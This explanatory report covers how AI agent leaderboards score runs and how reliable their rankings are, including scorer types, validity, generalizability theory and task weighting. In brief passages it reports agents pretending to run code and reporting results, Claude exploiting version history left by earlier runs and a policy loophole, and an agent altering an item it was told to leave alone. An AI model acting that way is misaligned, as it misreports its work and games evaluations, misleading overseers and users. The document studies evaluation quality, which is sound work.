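# Reliability of evaluations that rank AI agents by their behaviour in operation

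## How an agent evaluation turns runs into a ranking

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts in a software environment over several steps. It might repair code in a terminal, fill in forms in a browser or change records in a company's database. To find out which agent does such work best, researchers and companies give several agents the same tasks, score each attempt and rank the agents by their results in a table called a leaderboard. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that people base decisions about release, funding and deployment on such scores. But there are many steps between what an agent did and its place in the table, and a fault in any of them can change the order.

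### A flight change, from request to verdict

Suppose an airline customer has a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, leaving on 22 May and returning on 26 May, and asks the airline's support chat to move the return to 27 May. The reservation, tools and rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The request and the new fare are invented for illustration.

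The *model* is the language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot access a reservation on its own. The *scaffold* is the software around it, which gives the model the airline's rules and a list of tools, keeps track of the conversation and turns the model's output into calls to the booking database. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls one model together with one scaffold a *system*. It also notes that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for much the same thing, so a row labelled with only a model's name may describe a system.

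A *task* is a starting situation plus a criterion for success. The *environment* is everything the agent can act on or talk to, which here means the database, the tools and the customer. A second language model plays the customer from a written instruction that the agent never sees.

The agent asks for the customer's user ID and reservation number, as the rules require, and looks up the booking. It has to check the cabin class because the airline does not allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the booking tool would not block a forbidden change. The ticket is business class, so the agent searches for flights on 27 May and finds one for $839, compared with $779 for the original. It tells the customer that the change costs $60 and asks which card to charge. The rules also require it to list the details and get an explicit yes before it writes anything to the database. The customer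 agrees, the agent calls the update tool, and the reservation now has a new return flight. When the simulated customer has nothing more to ask, it sends a marker that ends the conversation. The full record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, is called the *trajectory*.

Only now does the scorer run. The task's author has supplied a *reference solution*, a list of the correct changes to the database. A program compares the final database with the one those changes produce, and it searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, in this case the characters "60". Yao and colleagues multiply the two results,

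$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. A run with the right flight and no mention of the price difference therefore scores zero, exactly like a run that cancelled the whole trip.

The evaluation then averages this verdict with all the others. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points. In the original 2024 results, gpt-4o led claude-3-opus on these tasks by 35.2% to 34.7%. If an agent attempts every task three times, a single verdict moves its average by two thirds of a point, which is more than the half-point gap between those two models.

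### Where scorers get their evidence

Some scorers check the state an agent left behind, while others check what it said and did during the run. The difference matters because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. This example is from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Scorer | Evidence | Use in the flight change |
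|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Behaviour of code the agent wrote, on prepared cases | None, unless the job were to repair the booking software |
| Comparison of end states | The database after the run | The return is on 27 May and nothing else differs |
| Text matching | The agent's messages or final answer | "60" occurs somewhere in the replies |
| Model-based judge | Whatever its prompt contains: messages, tool calls, end state | The agent listed the details and waited for a yes |
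| Human reviewer | The trajectory, the end state or both | The same, plus faults that nobody wrote a check for |

Unit tests, end-state comparison and text matching are all *programmed scorers*. They are cheap and quick, and they normally give the same verdict on the same input, but a program written to accept only one form of a correct answer will reject the others. A *model-based judge*, a language model that reads a run and judges it, handles free text better, but its verdicts on the same run can vary, and someone has to compare them with human verdicts before trusting them. Human review is slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends it mainly as a check on the automatic scorers. Many evaluations combine several of these methods.

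A judge can only assess what its prompt includes. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that pretended to run code and reported a result. A judge that received only the final answer could not tell this from real tool use, so Gritta and colleagues give their judge the whole trajectory.

### Behaviour that a completed task can hide

A scorer that checks only the final state, such as whether a flight is on the right day, can miss what the agent did along the way. In one run from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, the agent altered an item it was supposed to leave alone and changed it back in the next step. Such a scorer missed this, whereas an event log records both changes.

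The evaluation can miss broken rules in the same way. If the agent had changed the flight without waiting for the customer to agree, the final database would be identical and the run would still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass under their scheme is necessary but possibly not sufficient for a successful run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three attributes that a single "success" label combines: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. A scorer may track the first closely but miss the other two.

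Agents can rank differently depending on which of these attributes is used. Gritta and colleagues wrote a checklist of required steps for a question about Formula One results and had a model-based judge mark each step yes or no. An agent running on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but added up the points without the prescribed tool, and it scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. An agent on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure more closely and scored 97, but got the answer wrong. Ranking by answers would therefore produce a different winner from ranking by compliance, though a single question is little evidence about the two models in general.

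Cost is part of behaviour too, since two agents can finish the same task at very different prices. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report dollar cost alongside accuracy in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. In the logs, they also found agents that had used the wrong credit card to book flights.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes $\hat{p}$ for each task, and averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. An agent that always passes the same 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 25 has an average success rate of 50% and a consistency of 1. An agent that passes every task on half its attempts also averages 50%, but its consistency is 0. An airline could send the requests that the first agent always fails to human staff, but it couldn't do this with the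 second agent, because any request might fail. Rabanser and colleagues also measure how well an agent copes with altered conditions, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm it does when it breaks a constraint. A success rate measures none of this. Kirgis and colleagues point out, for example, that a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code both count as one failure.

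### Wrong verdicts, reliability and validity

A *false pass* is a run that the scorer counts as a success although the agent did not do the task. For example, an agent might book the correct flight but tell the customer that the difference is $160 instead of $60. The text match still succeeds because the message contains "60". A *false fail* is a run that the scorer counts as a failure although the agent did the task, or failed only because the task was broken. If the agent had written "sixty dollars", the answer would have been correct but the text match would have failed.

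It is sometimes unclear whether a scorer has wrongly failed an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used it to get the customer a better result than the reference solution. The scorer marked the run as a failure. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, considers the model's solution better. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether the task was to serve the customer within the letter of the rules or to apply the rules as the airline meant them. The task has to specify which of these it requires before the score can be judged correct or incorrect.

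*Reliability* is how far a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation under other acceptable conditions. For a leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues ask whether the order would persist with new tasks or a different scaffold. The usual term for the consistency of the scoring step alone is inter-rater reliability. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to describe the agent itself, which differs from the reliability of the evaluation because an erratic agent can land in the same place on a leaderboard every time if the evaluator averages enough runs.

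*Validity* is how far a score measures what people say it measures. The search for "60" is perfectly repeatable because it gives the same transcript the same verdict every time, but it also accepts the $160 mistake every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows the term content validity from psychological testing. The term concerns whether an evaluation covers everything it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. For a set of agent tasks, this is a question of *coverage*. A set of fifty airline requests may rank agents well on airline requests but poorly on customer service in general.

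*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for benchmark builders and distinguishes two conditions that connect an agent's ability to the verdict it receives. *Task validity* holds when an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* holds when a positive verdict means that the agent succeeded.

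The two links can break separately. The $160 reply breaks outcome validity, because the task was sound but the check was too loose. Task validity would break if the customer had held a basic economy ticket and wanted only a flight change, so that the correct response was to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned an empty message would then pass without having read the rules, and a more careful comparison of databases would not help, since the database would be exactly as it should be. Task validity also breaks when no agent can succeed, however capable, for instance because the reference solution needs a flight that the search tool never returns.

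Both links are inside the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues use the term external validity for the further question of whether an ability shown there carries over to a real airline.

### Why agents are harder to score than question-answering models

When a model answers a fixed question, a program compares one string with a reference, once. Agents rarely allow anything so simple.

An agent can reach the same correct result in many ways. For example, it could ask for the payment card before or after it searches for flights. A scorer that required one sequence of tool calls would fail good runs, so Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Gritta and colleagues argue nearly the reverse for medicine, finance and other critical uses, where a right answer is not acceptable if the agent skipped a step. The two positions conflict less than they seem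 to. A scorer should check for confirmation before the change because the airline's rules require it, but it should not enforce an order for the lookups, which the rules leave open.

The environment also changes between runs. The simulated customer phrases things differently each time and may volunteer the payment card or wait to be asked. Live websites change from week to week, so Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. Even a frozen environment can carry traces of earlier attempts. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by previous runs.

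Whether a run is graded at all may depend on what the agent does. Liu (2026) explains in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that in interactive tests the scorer starts when the episode formally ends, and that the episode ends only when the agent or the simulated customer does something specific, such as sending the closing marker. If a scaffold changes a flight correctly, sends a last message and shuts down before the customer can reply, the reservation is right but the scorer never checks it. Evaluation software usually stores a missing grade as a failure, so the run enters the average as a zero.

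Four choices by the evaluator can thus change how the same agents rank. If the scorer compares only end states, agents are not penalised for skipping the confirmation. If a language model judges the runs, changing the judge or rewording its prompt may change which runs are accepted. Cautious agents rank higher if the task corpus, the set of tasks on which the agents compete, contains many requests that agents should refuse. The headline metric, the single figure used to sort the table, may be the average over all runs, the share of tasks an agent passes every time, or a figure that takes cost into account.

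## Deciding whether to rank models or complete systems

Each row of an agent leaderboard is the score of a system, one model in one scaffold, but readers often take it as the score of the model. The two readings can produce different winners. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in each of four scaffolds and repeated every task four times. One set of tasks consisted of 45 software repairs from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in real code. Two of the models had these success rates, in per cent, in the scaffolds Codex CLI and OpenCode:

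| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 |
| Average | 33.3 | 47.5 | 40.4 |

A company that has to buy one of these four systems should choose MiniMax in OpenCode. It will use the model and scaffold together, so it does not need to know whether the 62.8% comes from the model, the scaffold or how well the two suit each other. A researcher who wants to know which model is better cannot tell from either column, because DeepSeek leads by 5.6 points in Codex CLI, MiniMax leads by 30.6 in OpenCode, and a third scaffold could give yet another result.

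MiniMax averages 6.3 points above the overall mean of 40.4, and OpenCode averages 7.1 above it. If these advantages added up, MiniMax in OpenCode would score 53.8. It scores 9.0 points more, a surplus called an *interaction*. Those points are signal for the buyer, because they are part of what the product can do, but error for the researcher, because they could vanish or change sign in another scaffold. The order of the models flips because the interaction is larger than MiniMax's general advantage. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is small for 45 tasks and might disappear if the test were repeated, but the 36-point swing between the columns is harder to dismiss.

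### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* is a method for working out how much of the variation in a set of scores is signal for a given question. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set it out in a 1972 book for use with psychological tests. For example, a pupil's mark on a school essay depends on the essay topic and the examiner as well as the pupil.

The analysis starts with the *object of measurement*, which is what the evaluator wants to compare, in this case the pupils. Topics and examiners are *facets*, conditions that vary but are not themselves of interest. For each facet, the evaluator names a *universe*, all the topics or examiners that would have served just as well as the ones used. A pupil's *universe score* is the average mark the pupil would get over that whole universe. A ranking is reliable if it is close to the order of the universe scores.

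The next step is to split the variance of the marks into components. Some of it comes from differences between pupils, some from how hard the topics are and some from how strict the examiners are. The rest comes from interactions, such as when one pupil does unusually well on one topic. If all pupils have the same examiners, an examiner who is equally strict with everyone cannot change the ranking, but one who is strict only with certain pupils can. So only the interactions that involve the pupil count as error in a ranking. Averaging reduces this error. With four examiners, the pupil-by-examiner variance contributes a quarter as much as it would with one.

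There are two coefficients, one for rankings and one for scores that people take at face value:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of the universe scores. The relative error $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the sum of the variances of the interactions that involve the object, each divided by the number of conditions the evaluator averaged over. The absolute error $\sigma^2_\Delta$ also includes effects that shift every object's score equally, such as a strict examiner, because these matter when the pass mark is fixed. Both coefficients range from 0 to 1.

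Whether something is an object or a facet depends on its role in the evaluation. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the patients are the objects and the language models are a facet, because the models do the rating. On an agent leaderboard, the models or the systems are the objects.

### The formula for ranking models

Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to agents, with tasks and scaffolds as facets. For one benchmark with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

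$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_i n_a}}.$$

The numerator $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The term $\sigma^2_{IM}$ is the variance from some models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds. The residual $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance in a single run, including the effect of chance.

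Since a run either passes or fails, Hardy and colleagues assume a hidden score behind each run instead of analysing percentages directly. The run passes if this score is above zero. The random part of the score follows a logistic distribution with a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. The other variances are on the same scale, the logarithm of the odds of success.

The three error terms below are calculated from invented variances of 1.0 for models, 1.5 for model-by-task, 0.5 for model-by-scaffold and 3.29 for the residual.

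| Design | Task term | Scaffold term | Residual term | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| 100 tasks, 6 scaffolds | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.80 |

The first two designs both need 600 runs per model. With 300 tasks, almost all the remaining error comes from having only two scaffolds, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that error. Even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by only 0.01, whereas spreading the same 600 runs over six scaffolds raises it by 0.11.

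A ranking of systems uses the same runs but sorts the variances differently. Model-by-scaffold interactions move from the error into the signal. The general differences between scaffolds, which cancel out of a ranking of models because they shift every model alike, count as signal too:

$$E\rho^2_{MA} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA}}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA} + (\sigma^2_{IM} + \sigma^2_{IA} + \sigma^2_{res})/n_i}.$$

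Suppose the variance between scaffolds is 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance is 1.0. With 300 tasks, the signal is 2.0 and the error is about 0.02, so the reliability is 0.99. The buyer can trust this ranking of complete systems much more than the researcher can trust the ranking of models, which has a reliability of 0.79, although both rankings come from the same data.

Hardy and colleagues also define *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how well two randomly chosen scaffolds agree about the order of the models on the same tasks:

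$$\rho_{AA'} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i + \sigma^2_{MA} + \sigma^2_{res}/n_i}.$$

It works like the agreement between two examiners. In the example it is 0.66, lower than 0.79 because each order now comes from a single scaffold.

Some decisions depend on the score itself, such as whether a model passes a threshold for release. The coefficient for these decisions is $\Phi$, which also counts variation in task difficulty and in the general strength of the scaffolds as error. If the variance in task difficulty is 5.0, $\Phi$ for the models in the example is 0.65. On the real data, Hardy and colleagues found that $\Phi$ was lower than the ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks where they compared the two, and near zero on several.

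### What 22 benchmarks show

The study covers 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine of these, with 29,923 runs, come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, and the other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many existing benchmarks. The nine include tests of web browsing, customer service, programming and reproducing scientific results. Together they involve 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

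Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the data. Only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a mild starting assumption about each variance to give a range of plausible values for it. The table gives their median estimates for the nine benchmarks. The last column shows how reliable the model ranking would be with unlimited tasks of the same kind.

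| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
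| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models. The number of tasks explains little of the difference. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the least reliable ranking of models, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and the most reliable. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and would bring no further benchmark above 0.75. The three benchmarks with three scaffolds are all among the four most reliable for ranking models, partly because the formula divides their scaffold term by three instead of two.

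Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide but do not overlap, so switching scaffolds changes the models' ranking far more on some benchmarks than on others.

Scaffolds also change which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues analysed all nine benchmarks together and estimated an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds that each solve half the tasks tie on the leaderboard, but they may solve largely different halves. A buyer with a narrow use in mind would need the results for individual tasks to see this difference.

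### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Someone who wants to know which model is the best agent in general has a further source of error, because a model may be strong on one benchmark and weak on the next. *AI Cartography* (2026), an earlier study by Hardy and others, treats every component that involves the benchmark as error for this purpose. With $n_b$ benchmarks of $n_i$ tasks each, the formula becomes

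$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{BM}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{BMA}}{n_b n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_b n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_b n_i n_a}}.$$

For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 when the tasks come from a single benchmark and 0.75 when they come from all nine. These figures can be approximately reproduced from the standard deviations they report, which correspond to variances of roughly 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model-by-benchmark, 0.13 for model-by-scaffold, 0.30 for the three-way interaction and 0.77 for model-by-task. With one scaffold and 135 tasks from one benchmark, the formula gives 0.45. With 15 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, it gives 0.73, mainly because the model-by-benchmark and three-way terms shrink to a ninth. More than half of the remaining error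 comes from using a single scaffold. Running five tasks from each benchmark in three scaffolds would also take 135 runs per model, and would raise the projected reliability to 0.83.

The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced design could reach a comparable reliability for about $19,000. If a reliability of 0.71 is acceptable, about 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough, at a cost of $8,144.

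They checked this by drawing 15 tasks per benchmark at random and ranking the models on those tasks, 500 times over. The rank correlation with the full leaderboard averaged 0.932, but the top model matched the full leaderboard's in only 83% of the draws, and models moved by four places on average. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the top model matched in 99% of the draws. The reduced design is therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but an evaluator who wants to name a winner needs more tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the full leaderboard includes the same runs as each sample.

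Predicting results on other benchmarks is a harder test of the estimates. Hardy and colleagues took four benchmarks from outside the nine, which test function calls, terminal work, software repair and customer service. They compared the ranking of the models on each with two rankings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one by plain average score and one by the model effects estimated in their analysis. Where the two sources had similar tasks, they first removed the overlapping benchmark. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.79 for the estimated model effects and 0.46 for the plain averages. The estimated effects did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero in every case. The adjustment probably helps, but the size of the improvement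 is unclear from these data.

### Where the estimates are weak

The most serious weakness is the small number of scaffolds. Each benchmark has two or three, and on some benchmarks hardly any model ran in more than one. The USACO data contain 13 models and 14 systems, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The SWE-bench Verified Mini data contain 24 models and 26 systems, so only two did. With so little overlap, the data can hardly show whether a good score is due to the model or to its pairing with a particular scaffold, so the analysis relies on its starting assumptions. The low figures for models on these two benchmarks, 0.375 and 0.543, mostly reflect missing comparisons and are not good evidence that scaffolds change how the models rank.

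The formulas also treat scaffolds as random draws from a universe of similar ones, but people design and select real scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two such scaffolds are weak evidence about the range a researcher might use. Developers also fit models to scaffolds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. A researcher could reasonably decide to study only one widely used scaffold. The model-by-scaffold variance then counts as signal, and in the worked example the reliability with 300 tasks rises to 0.99, but the result holds only for that scaffold.

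The coefficients also depend on which models are compared. If the models are all about equally good, $\sigma^2_M$ is small and the reliability is low, however well the benchmark is built. A benchmark that clearly separated the models of 2024 may therefore fail to separate those of 2026.

The hidden scale can make a benchmark look more reliable than it is when nearly every model fails. Every model on SciCode scored below 10%, so none solved more than six of the 65 tasks, yet SciCode has the second-highest reliability for models. A tiny difference in percentage points can be a large difference in log odds. Hardy and colleagues found lower reliability for such benchmarks when they analysed the raw scores.

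These figures don't measure whether the scorer was right. If a scorer always fails one scaffold's runs because they lack the expected closing message, it creates a consistent difference between systems, which the formula for systems counts as signal. Reliability can therefore reach 0.99 despite systematic grading faults, and auditors have found such faults in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data.

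### Experiments that run every model in every scaffold

Several experiments in 2026 ran every model in every scaffold, so no combinations were missing. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. By the standard formulas for this design, these shares would give a model ranking a reliability of about 0.79 with one scaffold and 0.95 with five, if the tasks stay the same.

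The other large comparison of average effects had a similar result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes the source of Hardy and colleagues' 13 additional benchmarks, reports that the range of effects across eight models is 5.2 times the range across four scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues could not tell from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard whether models or scaffolds vary more overall. The crossed experiment is better evidence on this, since most scaffolds in the leaderboard data appear on a single benchmark. However, the Harbor-Index analysis adds a model effect to a scaffold effect and has no term for their interaction. It therefore shows that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold, but not whether the order of the models changes from one scaffold to another.

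Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repairs and repeated many of the runs unchanged, to compare the effect of changing the scaffold with that of simply rerunning. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold and rerunning each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points for eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Many published scaffold effects may therefore be run-to-run variation, which a single run cannot reveal.

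Yet some pairings of model and scaffold had large effects in the same experiment. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points above one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Changing the scaffold also changed the middle of the model ranking on the 45 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last in all three scaffolds, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

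Other studies also found that the best pairing depends on the model and the work. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax, which did very well on software repairs in OpenCode, scored 21.0 in OpenCode and 87.0 in Codex CLI on a set of long planning tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 systems and found that the order of the models also changed between task sets, although each system attempted each task only once. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a change of up to 27 points for one model on a small set of customer-service tasks, but some of the reversals in that study depend on a single task.

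An interaction is the difference between a model's score in a particular scaffold and the score that the model's and scaffold's averages would predict. Its size depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in each of seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points more in the scaffold Goose than the two averages would predict. After the researchers removed one other model from the comparison, the difference fell to 1.9 points. An interaction measured in one study therefore does not transfer directly to another with a different group of models.

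A model and scaffold that work badly together often fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues recorded how often runs ended with any answer on two of the four kinds of medical task. For the same model, this rate differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the model Kimi K2.7 in a scaffold called Pi CLI. In 40.5% of attempts on one benchmark, the model described an action in its reasoning but produced neither the action nor any visible text.

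A buyer should count failures to deliver an answer in full, since a system that never delivers one is useless. A researcher may want to report them separately, because an update to the scaffold could quickly remove them. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Differences this large reflect the connection more than the ability of any model.

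For safety scores, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks and estimates the reliability of the model ranking at 0.251. The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from completely unreliable to very reliable. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at 59% of the variance, so adding scaffolds alone would not improve reliability much.

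The crossed experiments give more support to model rankings than the lowest figures from the leaderboard data do, at least when the models differ widely in ability. They also support Hardy and colleagues' point that when two models are nearly level, the choice of scaffold can decide which one comes first. An evaluator who wants to rank models should run all of them in the same set of scaffolds, average the results and publish the score for each pairing of model and scaffold. If there is money for only one scaffold, the evaluator should name it in the table's title.

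A table for buyers should give each system its own row, with the scaffold's version and settings. Even that may be too coarse. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five aspects of an agent's set-up on four scientific tasks, running each of 432 combinations five times per task. The amount of information the user gave the agent about the specialist software it needed had a larger effect than the size of the model or the time allowed. The three models came from a single family, so the choice of model might have mattered more with a wider range. Still, a buyer who gives agents detailed instructions could find that they rank differently than on a leaderboard where they had to work without such instructions.

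## Choosing tasks and checking what they cover

The mix of tasks in an evaluation can change which agent has the higher average score, even if every run is judged correctly. Suppose an airline's customers send two kinds of request, flight changes and refund disputes. Agent A completes 90% of the flight changes and 40% of the disputes, while agent B completes 75% and 60%. If flight changes make up 80% of the tasks, A leads by 80% to 72%. If the two kinds are equally common, B leads by 67.5% to 65%.

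A is 15 points ahead on flight changes and B is 20 points ahead on disputes. If $w$ is the weight of flight changes in the average, the agents tie when

$$15w = 20(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{20}{35} \approx 0.57.$$

A ranks first when flight changes carry more than 57% of the weight, and B does when they carry less. Someone who happens to write 60 flight-change tasks and 40 dispute tasks therefore puts A first, perhaps without knowing that the split affects the ranking.

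### From a population of work to a task corpus

To choose the split on purpose, the evaluator first defines the population, meaning the work that the ranking should describe. The definition has to be precise enough to sample from, such as "all requests that reached the airline's chat from January to June, each counted once" rather than "customer service". Weighting each request by the money at stake would define a different population, in which disputes might count for more.

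The evaluator then divides the population into groups on which agents are likely to differ and draws tasks at random from each. For the airline, the groups could be types of request, requests that the agent should refuse, and requests that need many steps. The number of tasks from a group doesn't have to match its weight in the average. If 100 tasks are split into 80 flight changes and 20 disputes, A's 40% on disputes means only 8 successes. If the agents' results are independent, the standard error of B's lead on disputes (the typical size of the chance error) is about 15 points with 20 disputes and about 10 with 50. The evaluator can therefore draw 50 tasks from each group and still give flight changes 80% of the weight.

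Many benchmarks weight each domain by the number of tasks it contains. *Dual Exam* (2026) compares ten agents on 1,088 items, and its physical, digital, social and scientific domains count for 48%, 23%, 18% and 10% of the main score because those are their shares of the items. With equal weights, GPT 6 Astra stays first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth to second. DeepSeek had the second-best score on the scientific items, whose weight increases from 10% to 25%. The agents in second to fifth place were also within 0.9 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them.

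Related tasks can also give a group extra weight. Ten of the 109 scientific items in *Dual Exam* are checkpoints derived from code-repair tasks. An agent that handles those repairs well may get credit twice for much the same work.

### Changing the weights and removing groups

The evaluator can recompute the ranking under other plausible weights. One option is to average by domain instead of by task, which *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) discussed for machine-learning benchmarks in general. Calculating the weight at which two leading agents swap ranks is more informative.

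The weights in one real contest were close to the point at which the winner changes. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment. Planning counted for 40% of the final score and execution for 60%. The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, was 2.7 points ahead of WaterLevel in execution and 3.5 points behind in planning. By the same calculation as for the airline, the two teams tie when execution counts for 56%. The organisers had good reasons to favour execution, which they considered harder and closer to real use, but those reasons give little basis for choosing 60% over 55%, at which WaterLevel would have finished ahead.

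A component's actual weight can also differ from its stated weight. The organisers meant a semantic-match score to count for 10% of each track, but they left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other components ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Rescaling it to 0 to 100 would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weight and scale, and the official winner stayed first in 44% of them. Some of those combinations give one track no weight, so the 44% is not the probability that the right team won.

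In a leave-one-group-out test, the evaluator removes each group in turn and ranks the agents on the rest to see whether one group is responsible for the result. *DashArena* (2026) applied both tests to eight models that build interactive data dashboards. Weighting the topics equally swapped only two models, whose scores were already too close to separate. Removing any one topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, so Kendall's τ with the full ranking (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order) was at least 0.857.

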